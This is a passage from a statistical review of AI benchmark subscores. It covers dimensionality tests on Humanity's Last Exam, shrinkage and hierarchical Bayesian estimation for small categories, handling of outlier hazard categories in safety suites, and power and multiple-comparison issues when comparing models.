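Sharma and colleagues tested whether HLE's eight subjects measure different abilities. With only 29 models, they couldn't use the standard method, confirmatory factor analysis, so they calculated four simpler statistics.

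**Clustering by subject.** Each question has a list of 29 results, one per model. If subjects were distinct, questions in the same subject would have similar lists. The team used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the lists varied most. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in those directions.

The team estimated how much each pair of questions should correlate because of general ability and subtracted this from the actual correlation. If subjects were distinct, the remainder should be larger for two questions in the same subject than for two in different subjects. The difference was only 0.016 standard deviations.

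**Ability by subject.** For the four subjects with at least 50 questions, they estimated each model's ability from that subject alone. These estimates correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87.

**Rankings by subject.** The median correlation between subjects' rankings of the models, as mentioned earlier, was 0.43.

Noise affects all of these numbers, so none of them means much alone. The team compared them with its simulated single-ability data and counted a real result as evidence of distinct subjects only if fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets produced a result as extreme. For clustering, the labels had to explain more than 4.2% of the variation.

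| Statistic | Real value | Average with a single ability | Position among single-ability datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by subject labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 75th percentile |
| Difference in leftover correlations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 65th percentile |
| Lowest correlation with overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36th percentile |
| Median correlation between rankings | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6th percentile |

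The first three results are what one would expect if every subject measured the same ability. Noise alone would lower the correlation to 0.81, so that figure is not evidence that mathematics is partly distinct.

To find out what the tests could miss, Sharma and colleagues also simulated models with two or three separate abilities, each covering several subjects. The next table shows how often each statistic detected the separate abilities. The first figure in each cell is for two abilities and the second is for three. The top row is for models with only one ability, so every detection there is a false alarm.

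| Correlation between abilities | Clustering | Leftover correlations | Rankings | Ability by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% / 33% | 26% / 37% | 13% / 14% | 9% / 12% |
| 0.8 | 79% / 79% | 55% / 72% | 26% / 31% | 21% / 17% |
| 0.7 | 97% / 97% | 72% / 87% | 50% / 56% | 37% / 57% |
| 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 84% / 97% | 80% / 97% | 74% / 85% |
| 0.0 | 100% / 100% | 75% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

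The clustering test would usually have found abilities that correlate at 0.8 or less, so its negative result is good evidence against broad, clearly separate abilities. But when abilities correlate at 0.9, the test would have missed them about two times in three.

The rankings, however, suggest more than one ability. Fewer than 1% of the single-ability datasets had a median correlation as low as 0.43, which is typical of abilities that correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6. Checking four statistics makes an extreme result more likely by chance, but multiplying the probability by four to allow for this still gives only about 2.4%. Each of the eight subjects may have a small component of its own, which would make the rankings disagree but might hardly show in the three main directions of variation. The simulations didn't include this case.

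Under Benton's formula, if the eight subjects are treated as equal in size, the mathematics subscore, with an estimated reliability of 0.81, has added value if the true correlations between subjects are below about 0.81. Engineering, with a reliability of 0.50, needs correlations below about 0.55. If the clustering result is the better guide to these correlations, probably no subject has added value, but if the rankings are the better guide, the mathematics subscore is worth reporting and the engineering one is borderline at best.

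A wider analysis with 36 models gave similar results, though the team didn't run new simulations to calibrate it. These findings apply only to text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of HLE. Most HLE questions are short-answer, which leaves less room for guessing and might separate the subjects better.

### Other benchmarks

HLE is not unusual in having more categories than distinct abilities. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated the "effective dimensionality" of 22 benchmarks. If λᵢ is the variance in models' results along the *i*th independent direction,

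effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and *K* if *K* directions share it equally. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had a value of 1.1. A function-calling test with 20 categories had a value of 1.5. BigCodeBench, a coding test with a single label, had a value of 29, although only eight or nine of its dimensions stood out from noise. The number of labels is thus a poor guide to how many different things a benchmark measures.

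Low dimensionality doesn't prove that subscores are useless, though, because a large enough category can reveal small differences. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics subjects and ability in all others. Even so, with thousands of questions in each group, the data clearly supported two abilities rather than one. In this case, a subscore with a reliability of 0.965 would be certain to pass Haberman's test. Reaching that reliability would take about 490 questions like HLE's.

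Paquin and Jain also checked whether the difference matters in practice. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 22% were not among the 50 best in science and mathematics. A random set of the same number of questions would displace 14.4%, and random groups of whole subjects displaced 22.4%. So the top 50 depends somewhat on the choice of subjects, but separating science and mathematics from the rest changes it about as much as grouping subjects at random.

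### What a total can hide

The strongest reason to keep subscores is that a total can misrepresent how a model performs in individual subjects. A model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology might average 70%, which is wrong for both subjects. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) make this argument in *The Flaw of Averages* and propose a measure called Harmony, which is meant to be high when a model performs evenly across a benchmark.

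They first sort the questions into groups that a model treats alike, judging by the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Group *i* contains a share *wᵢ* of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is *aᵢ*. With μ as the overall accuracy and *k* as the number of groups,

*Kᵢ* = exp( −( (*aᵢ* − μ) / *h* )² )

*pᵢ* = *wᵢKᵢ* / Σ *wⱼKⱼ*

Harmony = −( Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* ) / ln *k*

A group whose accuracy is far from the average gets a small *pᵢ*, which usually lowers Harmony. Harmony reaches its maximum of 1 only when all the *pᵢ* are equal.

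Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied Harmony to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. In ARC-Easy, a school science test, questions on biology outweighed those on geography, physics and chemistry. When the team removed very similar questions, accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. So on some benchmarks the total depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the designers included. In two models that the team followed through training, Harmony dipped early and then rose steadily while total accuracy barely moved, which suggests a real change that the totals didn't show.

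But Harmony can't show which subscores to trust. Small groups will have different accuracies by chance even if a model is equally good at everything, and the main analysis doesn't compare Harmony with the value that chance would produce. The scale *h* is also proportional to the typical spread of the group accuracies, except when the spread is very small, so gaps of 20 points can give the same Harmony as gaps of 5 points in the same pattern. Harmony can also be low when performance is even. It is 0.47 if two groups have the same accuracy but one contains 90% of the questions.

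Haberman's test and Harmony also address different questions. PRMSE measures how well a score captures differences between test-takers. If every model scores 40 points lower on plant biology than on microbiology, the plant biology subscore may fail Haberman's test, but anyone using a model for plant biology still needs to know about the gap. An evaluator can report the average gap across all models, which is much more precise than the gap for a single model.

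*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) offers better evidence that a total misses something. It treats whole benchmarks as the categories of a leaderboard. Across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Four benchmarks of economically valuable work, including GDPval, did not form a factor of their own. Yet when Zhu left out one of these four and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors did better than a single general index. They reduced squared error by 0.037, or about 4% of the variance in scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors were more accurate with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but less accurate with tree-based ones. The result suggests that a single index can lose a little useful information even when no separate factor is visible.

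### Do rules from human tests apply to AI models?

Sinharay's thresholds come from human examinees, and AI models differ from them in ways that affect both sides of Haberman's comparison. One difference is that small language models tend to be worse than large ones at almost everything, which makes categories look closely related. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. This factor partly reflected the number of parameters in each model. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, but fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size.

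The correlation between two tests can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. In that group, no weighted average of the two scores, with positive weights, could correlate above 0.42 with both. A total would be a poor guide to at least one of them, so separate scores would be essential.

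When the models being compared are similar, their true category scores are less correlated, but their subscores are also less reliable, and the two effects can cancel out. For example, suppose a suite has eight equal categories, and general ability contributes 0.72 of each subscore's variance, category-specific ability 0.08, and noise 0.20. The subscore has a PRMSE of 0.80 and the total has 0.88. In a group of similar models, where the variance from general ability is a quarter as large and the rest is unchanged, the true correlation between categories drops from 0.90 to 0.69. But the PRMSE of the subscore also drops, to 0.57, and that of the total drops to 0.65, so the total is still the better predictor of the true subscore by about the same margin.

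Thousands of examinees are enough to calculate both PRMSEs quite precisely, but 29 models are not. With so few models, the reliability of a small subscore is very uncertain, and the PRMSE of the total depends on corrected correlations, which are even less certain. Sinharay and colleagues conclude that subscores have no added value when a corrected correlation exceeds 1. But in a sample of 29 models, the corrected correlation between mathematics and engineering would exceed 1 about one time in six even if the true correlation were 0.8.

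The formulas hold for AI models because they follow from the definitions of true score and error. The thresholds of 20 items and 0.85 don't transfer as easily, since they depend on how informative the items are and how much the test-takers differ. An evaluator therefore has to apply Haberman's test to the kind of models that readers will compare. With only a few dozen models, the data often can't settle whether a subscore adds anything to the total score.

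## Can data from other categories improve a small subscore?

Haberman's test compares two estimates of a true subscore, one from the observed subscore and one from the total score. An evaluator can also combine them, and the combination is usually more accurate than either. This is a form of shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of related estimates. Shrinkage works well when categories resemble each other, but it can hide a real outlier by moving its estimate too close to the average.

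### Combining a subscore with the total

Haberman's weighted average has this form:

estimate = average subscore + *a* × (subscore − average subscore) + *b* × (total − average total)

The weights *a* and *b* depend on the reliabilities and standard deviations of the two scores and on the correlations between subscores. For mathematics in the test for prospective teachers, Sinharay and colleagues give *a* = 0.62 and *b* = 0.11. For their imaginary candidate, who scored 12 in mathematics and 75 in total, the estimated true mathematics score is

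19.4 + 0.62 × (12 − 19.4) + 0.11 × (75 − 78.6) = 14.42

The subscore alone gave 13.1 and the total alone gave 18.3. The combined estimate stays close to 13.1 because the mathematics subscore is fairly reliable. Mathematics questions also count twice, in the subscore and in the total. One more right answer raises the estimate by 0.73 in mathematics and by 0.11 in any other subject.

The table compares the three estimates by their PRMSE. The last column shows how many questions a category would need, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, for its own subscore to match the weighted average. Each category has 30 questions.

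| Category | Subscore alone | Total alone | Weighted average | Questions needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 49 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 35 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 56 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 57 |

For science, using the total improves the subscore as much as adding 27 science questions would. Mathematics gains least, because its subscore was already the most reliable and the total predicts mathematics only slightly better than social studies.

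An augmented subscore generalizes the weighted average by giving every other category its own weight, so that closely related categories count for more. In the teacher test, its PRMSE is the same as the weighted average's in three categories and 0.01 higher in social studies. Sinharay found hardly any difference between the two methods in other tests either, so the simpler weighted average is usually enough.

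Either method can be hard to explain to the public, because a candidate's reading score then depends partly on answers about science. Sinharay and colleagues suggest presenting the adjusted score as a better prediction of how the candidate would do on another version of the test.

### Borrowing from the same model's other results

The weights for the teacher test come from thousands of candidates. An AI evaluator may have a few dozen models, or only one. With one model, the evaluator can still shrink each category's score towards a prediction from that model's other categories:

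estimate = *w* × (category score) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction)

*w* = *A* / (*A* + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the category score, and *A* is the variance of the true category scores around their predictions. Suppose the prediction is 50%, true scores typically differ from it by 10 points, and a category scores 30%. With a standard error of 15 points, *w* is 0.31 and the estimate moves to 44%. With a standard error of 5 points, *w* is 0.80 and the estimate moves only to 34%.

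In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 12 multiple-choice datasets and four small language models. They drew 1,000 samples from each dataset and compared the estimates with each category's score on the full dataset. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 30% on average compared with plain category scores. The intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true score at least 90% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%. In categories with 15 questions or fewer, the estimates mostly followed the prediction.

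The choice of prediction matters a great deal. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 questions sampled from each. Plain scores had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. When they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and grouped the task types by benchmark, the typical error fell to 5.9 points. Matching that accuracy with plain scores would take nearly 50 questions per task type.

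Pulling a subscore towards a common average helps little because categories differ in difficulty. If every model does badly on a category, pulling a low score there up towards the average makes the estimate worse. Haberman's weighted average avoids this problem by starting from the average for that category. A poor prediction can also harm the estimate. One method used a single older model's answers without adjusting for how weakly they predicted phi-4's, and its typical error was 10.6 points.

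Very small categories can cause two problems. When a model gets every item in a category wrong, the score's standard error is zero, so *w* equals 1 and the score doesn't shrink at all. A statistical model for counts, such as the binomial, avoids this. The variance *A* can also come out as zero when the categories differ no more than they would from noise alone. Every estimate then equals its prediction, even if some true scores are different. A prior on the spread between categories can avoid this.

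Shrinkage also helps most when a category has little data of its own. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) applied it to individual questions in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, using five runs on each to estimate performance over 60 runs. Sharing information between questions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 points in sets of 30 questions, and from 13.7 to 1.4 points in sets of 3,600. But when there were enough runs to calculate the result directly, doing so was more accurate.

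### HiBayES

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the category scores and the amount of shrinkage together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, developed one framework for this. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A simple version works as follows:

1. Treat the number of right answers in category *j* as a binomial count with its own success rate, *pⱼ*.
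2. Convert each rate to log-odds, θⱼ = ln( *pⱼ* / (1 − *pⱼ*) ), which can take any value. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0.
3. Assume that the θⱼ come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the categories are similar and their estimates shrink a lot.
4. Choose priors for μ and σ, and check that they imply plausible scores.
5. Use a computer to draw thousands of combinations of μ, σ and the θⱼ, in proportion to how probable they are given the data and the priors. The drawn values for a category give its estimate and interval.
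6. Fit other models and compare how well each would predict new data. HiBayES uses the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises flexibility.

In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. They get 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Combining all the answers would give about 78%, because reasoning has five times as many items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two categories. But with so many items, the model hardly moves the category scores toward the overall estimate, so the example doesn't test how the method handles small counts.

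The prior on σ would have a much larger effect in a small category, because ten items can't override a narrow prior the way thousands can. The example uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2. If σ is 0.1 and the typical success rate is 50%, then 95% of categories have rates between 45% and 55%. The example's categories are much further apart, at 47% and 84%.

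Another example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task for each AI model. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. WAIC favoured a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate over two simpler ones, one of which also left out how much reasoning the AI models did. In the favoured model, more reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. WAIC compares how well the statistical models predict, but doesn't measure how close the shrunken estimates are to the truth. None of the examples compares those estimates with known success rates.

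In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two scores as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule is risky for small categories because having few items makes the interval wide, and a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one even if the true scores are far apart.

### NIST's mixed models

The 2026 report by NIST recommends a related method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its standard form,

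log-odds of a right answer = ability of the AI model + easiness of the question

The easiness values come from a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. "Generalized" means the statistical model can handle right-or-wrong answers. "Mixed" means it combines fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones, such as the easiness of the sampled questions. To estimate generalized accuracy, one averages an AI model's chance of success over the distribution of questions.

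NIST tested generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, simple averages had the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and GLMMs narrowed them further. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates, and the intervals from simple averages were valid but wider than necessary.

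The GLMMs also showed that chemistry questions were harder for these models than physics or biology questions, which an evaluator could consider when comparing a model's subscores. A small category could also benefit because answers from 22 models give much more information about how its questions vary than answers from one model do. But NIST compared intervals only for the whole benchmark, so the gain for a single subject is unknown.

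The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A standard GLMM assumes that question difficulties are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, and that runs on the same question are independent given ability and difficulty. It also assumes that a more able AI model has the same advantage, in log-odds, on every question. A model that is strong overall but weak in chemistry violates this last assumption, which is a problem for subscores. An evaluator can add a term for each combination of model and category, but those terms are estimated from the same few items and so need shrinkage too. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, and reports good results for GLMMs that are "well specified".

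### When a hazard category stands out

Suppose a safety suite has ten items in each hazard category, and a model fails 6 of the 10 in one category. In the other categories its failure rates average 10% and mostly lie between 1% and 26%. A Beta(2, 18) prior describes this pattern. It has the same effect as 20 additional runs with 2 failures, so the shrunken estimate is

(6 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 27%

The Wilson interval for 6 failures out of 10 is 31% to 83%. After shrinkage, the 95% interval is 13% to 44%. The probability that the model fails more than half the time is 73% with a flat prior and 0.4% with the Beta(2, 18) prior.

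If this category is like the others, 27% is the better estimate. When true rates follow the Beta(2, 18) distribution, a category has a 0.26% chance of 6 or more failures in 10 runs. But in a suite with 314 categories, like AIR-Bench 2024, there is a 56% chance that at least one category has such a result. The highest failure rate in a large suite is often partly due to chance, and shrinkage corrects for this.

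If the category is a real outlier, shrinkage makes the estimate much worse. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error over many repetitions of a ten-run test.

| True failure rate | Error without shrinkage | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 25% | 13.7 points | 11.0 points |
| 60% | 15.5 points | 33.7 points |

Shrinkage cuts the error by two-thirds in an ordinary category but more than doubles it in the dangerous one. Fogliato et al. and Kawano et al. found improvements averaged over many categories, which could hide a few errors like this. In a safety evaluation, underestimating one serious hazard may matter more than small improvements in every other category.

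Ten runs are too few to show which case applies, so the evaluator must consider why hazards might differ. A developer's safety training may have covered most hazards but missed one. Results can differ even between closely related categories, as they did for hate speech about age and about occupation in AIR-Bench 2024. Shrinking the occupation score towards those of the most closely related categories would have understated the problem.

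### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to publish both the raw rate and the shrunken rate, along with the counts and the prior. For example, 6 failures in 10 runs gives a raw rate of 60%, or 27% after shrinkage with a Beta(2, 18) prior. A reader who thinks this hazard differs from the others can then use the raw rate.

Evaluators should also test the prior, which they can do by calculating how likely the result would be if the prior were correct. A probability of 0.26% is a warning in a suite with 10 categories, but much less so in one with 300. Evaluators should leave the suspicious category out when estimating the prior, since it would otherwise influence the prior used to judge it.

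Another check is to try several priors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines data sharing between related categories with imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of one and gives a range of answers. The estimate for the hazard category depends heavily on the prior, falling from 43% to 20% as the prior's weight rises from 5 to 40 runs while its average stays at 10%.

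An evaluator can also fit models with and without sharing information between categories and compare their predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this for a trial that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. A model that shared information across the trial's five tasks did better in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting. Kawano and colleagues developed a cross-validation score for choosing between plain and shrunken category estimates. In one sample of users' ratings of chatbot replies, it ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors. But a method can have the best average score across categories and still fail badly on one of them.

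Allowing categories to differ more, which means a larger σ in a model like HiBayES, reduces the danger. The next table shows the most probable failure rate for the hazard category at fixed values of σ, given 6 failures in 10 runs and a typical rate of 10%.

| σ | Range that contains 95% of categories | Estimate for the hazard category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% to 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4% to 23% | 22% |
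| 1 | 2% to 44% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 85% | 54% |

A larger σ also reduces shrinkage in ordinary categories, so they lose some of the benefit of shrinkage. A mixture of two priors can avoid most of this loss. Suppose the evaluator assigns 95% probability to the Beta(2, 18) prior and 5% to a flat prior, in case the category is unlike the others. The estimated failure rate for a category with 6 failures in 10 runs is then 49%, while the estimate for a category with 1 failure in 10 stays at about 10%.

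Tironi and colleagues fit mixtures of up to four Beta distributions and used a statistical criterion to choose the number. With five runs on each of 3,600 science questions, the result was always a single distribution. Sparse data may therefore not reveal a small group of outliers, so a safety evaluator may have to include the second prior deliberately.

Sinharay and colleagues describe another solution from educational testing, Yen's objective performance index. It combines a subscore with a prediction from the whole test, unless the two differ significantly, in which case it uses the subscore alone. Under a similar rule based on an exact one-sided 5% test, a category with 6 failures in 10 runs would keep its 60% failure rate if the predicted rate were 10%, because a true rate of 10% would produce 6 or more failures only about once in 6,800 sets of 10 runs. But the rule needs at least 4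 failures in 10 runs to reject a rate of 10%. A category with a true rate of 30% would have that many only 35% of the time, so the rule would usually miss the difference.

### Merging categories or writing more items

An evaluator who doesn't want to use a statistical model can merge small categories. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of combining physics theory and physics applications into one physics subscore. In Humanity's Last Exam, merging the 26 physics questions (estimated reliability 0.59) with the 18 engineering questions (0.50) would raise the estimated reliability to 0.71 if both sets measure the same ability.

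Merging is simple to explain, but it assumes more than shrinkage does. It weights every item equally, so the score depends on how many items each category contributes, and it leaves no separate estimate for any category. If the evaluator merged the hazard category with 19 others that had 10 runs each and 19 failures in total, the failure rate would be 25 out of 200, or 12.5%. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, similarly notes that grouping tasks more coarsely gives precise results sooner but can hide differences. Merging is safest when the categories have similar content and the evaluator decides to merge them before seeing the results.

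Writing more items is the only option that adds evidence about the category itself. Even ten new items would help the hazard category a lot. If the true failure rate were 27%, the model would fail 6 or more of them only about 3% of the time, compared with 63% of the time if the true rate were 60%. Shrinking the estimate without new items can't distinguish these cases. The prior also loses influence as runs accumulate, but slowly. If the model kept failing 60% of the time, the estimate with the Beta(2, 18) prior would take 80 runs to reach 50%.

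Evaluators can fund some of the extra testing by running fewer tests on categories whose scores are already precise. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, presents software that stops testing a category once its interval is narrow enough. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software treats the interval as five times wider to avoid stopping before a rare success can appear. No trial had a success rate low enough to trigger this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately. The savings can fund more runs, but new items may still need expensive specialists.

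## What does noise do to comparisons and effect sizes?

People mostly use subscores to compare models. They want to know which model is better at chemistry, and by how much. The answer is a difference between two scores, so the errors of both add up, as they do in a profile of one model. If the errors are independent,

standard error of the difference = √( (SE of A)² + (SE of B)² )

Suppose model A has a true success rate of 50% in some category, model B has 60%, and each answers its own set of 20 items. The standard errors of their scores are 11.2 and 11.0 points. The standard error of the difference is 15.7 points, which is more than the true difference of 10 points.

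A p-value is how often two equally good models would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. Here, a difference must exceed about 31 points (1.96 × 15.7) to be significant.

Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that checking whether two models' error bars overlap, as many people do instead, doesn't show whether their scores differ significantly. In the example, a 35-point difference would be significant, but the two 95% intervals overlap until the scores are about 43 points apart.

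### Pairing models on the same items

Models should be compared on the same items, because much of the effect of an unusually hard set of items then cancels out in the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation.

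Suppose A and B answer the same 20 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

B is ahead by 10 points. The models agree on 16 items, which contribute nothing to the difference, so all the evidence comes from the other four. If *d* is the share of items on which they disagree and δ is the difference between their scores,

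paired standard error = √( (*d* − δ²) / *n* ) = √( (0.20 − 0.01) / 20 ) = 9.7 points

This is well below the unpaired 15.7. The reduction depends on how strongly the models' results correlate across items, and in this table the correlation is 0.61.

With so few disagreements, though, the normal approximation is unreliable for judging significance. McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as a coin flip, because two equally good models are equally likely to win it. Four flips give a split of 3 to 1 or more uneven 62.5% of the time, so the table is little evidence that B is better. The software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses this exact test whenever two models disagree on fewer than 25 items.

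The exact test can't give a result significant at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements. If all the disagreements favour B, the p-value is 6.25% with five and 3.1% with six. On 20 items, B therefore has to lead by at least 30 points, almost the same lead as an unpaired test requires. The usual paired formula would accept a split of 4 to 0 as significant, although four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

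Pairing helps much more in larger categories. Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the paired standard error of a difference was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore roughly halves the variance of the difference. For two models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, it lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8.

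Repeated runs can reduce it further, to between 2 and 4 points. More runs do little to improve the estimate of a single model's score once most of the error comes from the choice of items. But similar models tend to do badly on the same items, so most of the noise in a paired difference comes from variation between runs, which more runs reduce. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With 20 questions and the same assumptions, it falls from 42 points to 24, so even with many runs, only large differences can be detected in a small category. Wang's results come only from tests with right and wrong answers and don't account for groups of related items.

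### When a test has little power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a formula for estimates that follow a normal curve. If *D* is the true difference, *s* is its standard error, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*,

power = Φ( *D*/*s* − 1.96 ) + Φ( −*D*/*s* − 1.96 )

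The first term is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction. For the unpaired models with true rates of 50% and 60%, *D*/*s* is 0.64, so the terms are 9.3% and 0.5%. The power is their sum, about 10%, which means that about nine out of ten such tests would find no significant difference.

Even the one test in ten that reaches significance would exaggerate the size of the difference. An observed difference has to be at least 31 points to be significant, which is more than three times the true difference. Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. Here the ratio is 3.8. They call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. About 5% of significant results in this example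 would show A, the weaker model, ahead.

The table repeats the calculation for larger categories. The true difference is 10 points throughout, and each model answers its own items.

| Items per model | Smallest significant difference | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 10% | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 50 | 19 points | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
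| 100 | 14 points | 30% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 200 | 10 points | 52% | 1.4 times | under 0.01% |
| 385 | 7 points | 80% | 1.1 times | under 0.01% |

Reaching the usual target of 80% power takes 385 items per model. If the models answered the same items and agreed as often as in the two-by-two table, about 150 items would be enough. Even with this pairing, McNemar's exact test on 20 items would detect the difference only about 3% of the time.

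Wang considers a possible defence of very small tests: models can't guess the answers to very hard problems. A single success on an important open problem would be enough to impress anyone. But a test made up of such problems will usually produce no successes and therefore no information. Once models solve some of the problems, the ordinary statistical standards apply again.

### Choosing a realistic effect size

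These calculations need an assumed true difference. Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the data, because the observed difference is often exaggerated, which makes the test look more powerful than it was.

For example, a study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of 1.5%. But other research on sex ratios had found effects of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, significant estimates from a study of this size would be 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

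The difference between two AI models' total scores can serve as an outside estimate of the true difference between them in a single category. If both models score near 50% overall and are 3 points apart, about 3 points is a reasonable guess for a category where nobody has a specific reason to expect more. If that guess is correct and the category has 20 unpaired items, statistically significant differences would exaggerate the true difference by a factor of 12 on average, and 29% of them would have the wrong sign.

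Gelman himself doesn't normally use these tools, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all (*More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman, 2016). Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, because Gelman's original paper with Carlin recommends the calculations much more forcefully. The criticism is fair, but anyone who looks only at significant differences will still see exaggerated ones when power is low.

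A better practice is to report every difference with its interval, whether or not it is significant. If model A gets 10 of 20 items right and model B gets 12 of a different 20, the usual 95% interval for the difference (B minus A) is −21 to 41 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues find that this kind of interval is too narrow when there are few items and recommend a Bayesian one, which is calculated by drawing many pairs of success rates from the two models' posteriors and taking the difference for each pair. With flat priors, the same draws give a probability of about 73% that B is better, which is easier to interpret than "not significant".

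### The best and worst of many categories

Suppose a model has a true success rate of exactly 50% in each of eight categories, with 20 items in each. On average, its highest category score will be about 66% and its lowest about 34%, a difference of 32 points. A reader could easily mistake this noise for a real strength and a real weakness.

The usual test doesn't prevent this mistake, because its limit of about 31 points applies to two categories that the evaluator chose in advance. The gap between the best and worst of eight equal categories will exceed that limit about half the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would require a limit of about 48 points.

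The same problem arises when an evaluator compares two models in many categories. If there are no true differences, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so for *m* independent tests

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

When there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 34% across eight independent tests and 64% across 20. With one such test for each of the 314 risks in AIR-Bench 2024, an evaluator should expect about 16 false alarms. Exact tests on a few items produce fewer, because their true false-alarm rate is often well below 5%.

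There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% limit by the number of tests.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it detects more real differences.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported findings to 5%. It compares the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 5%/*m*, finds the largest *k* that passes, and accepts that result and all the smaller ones.

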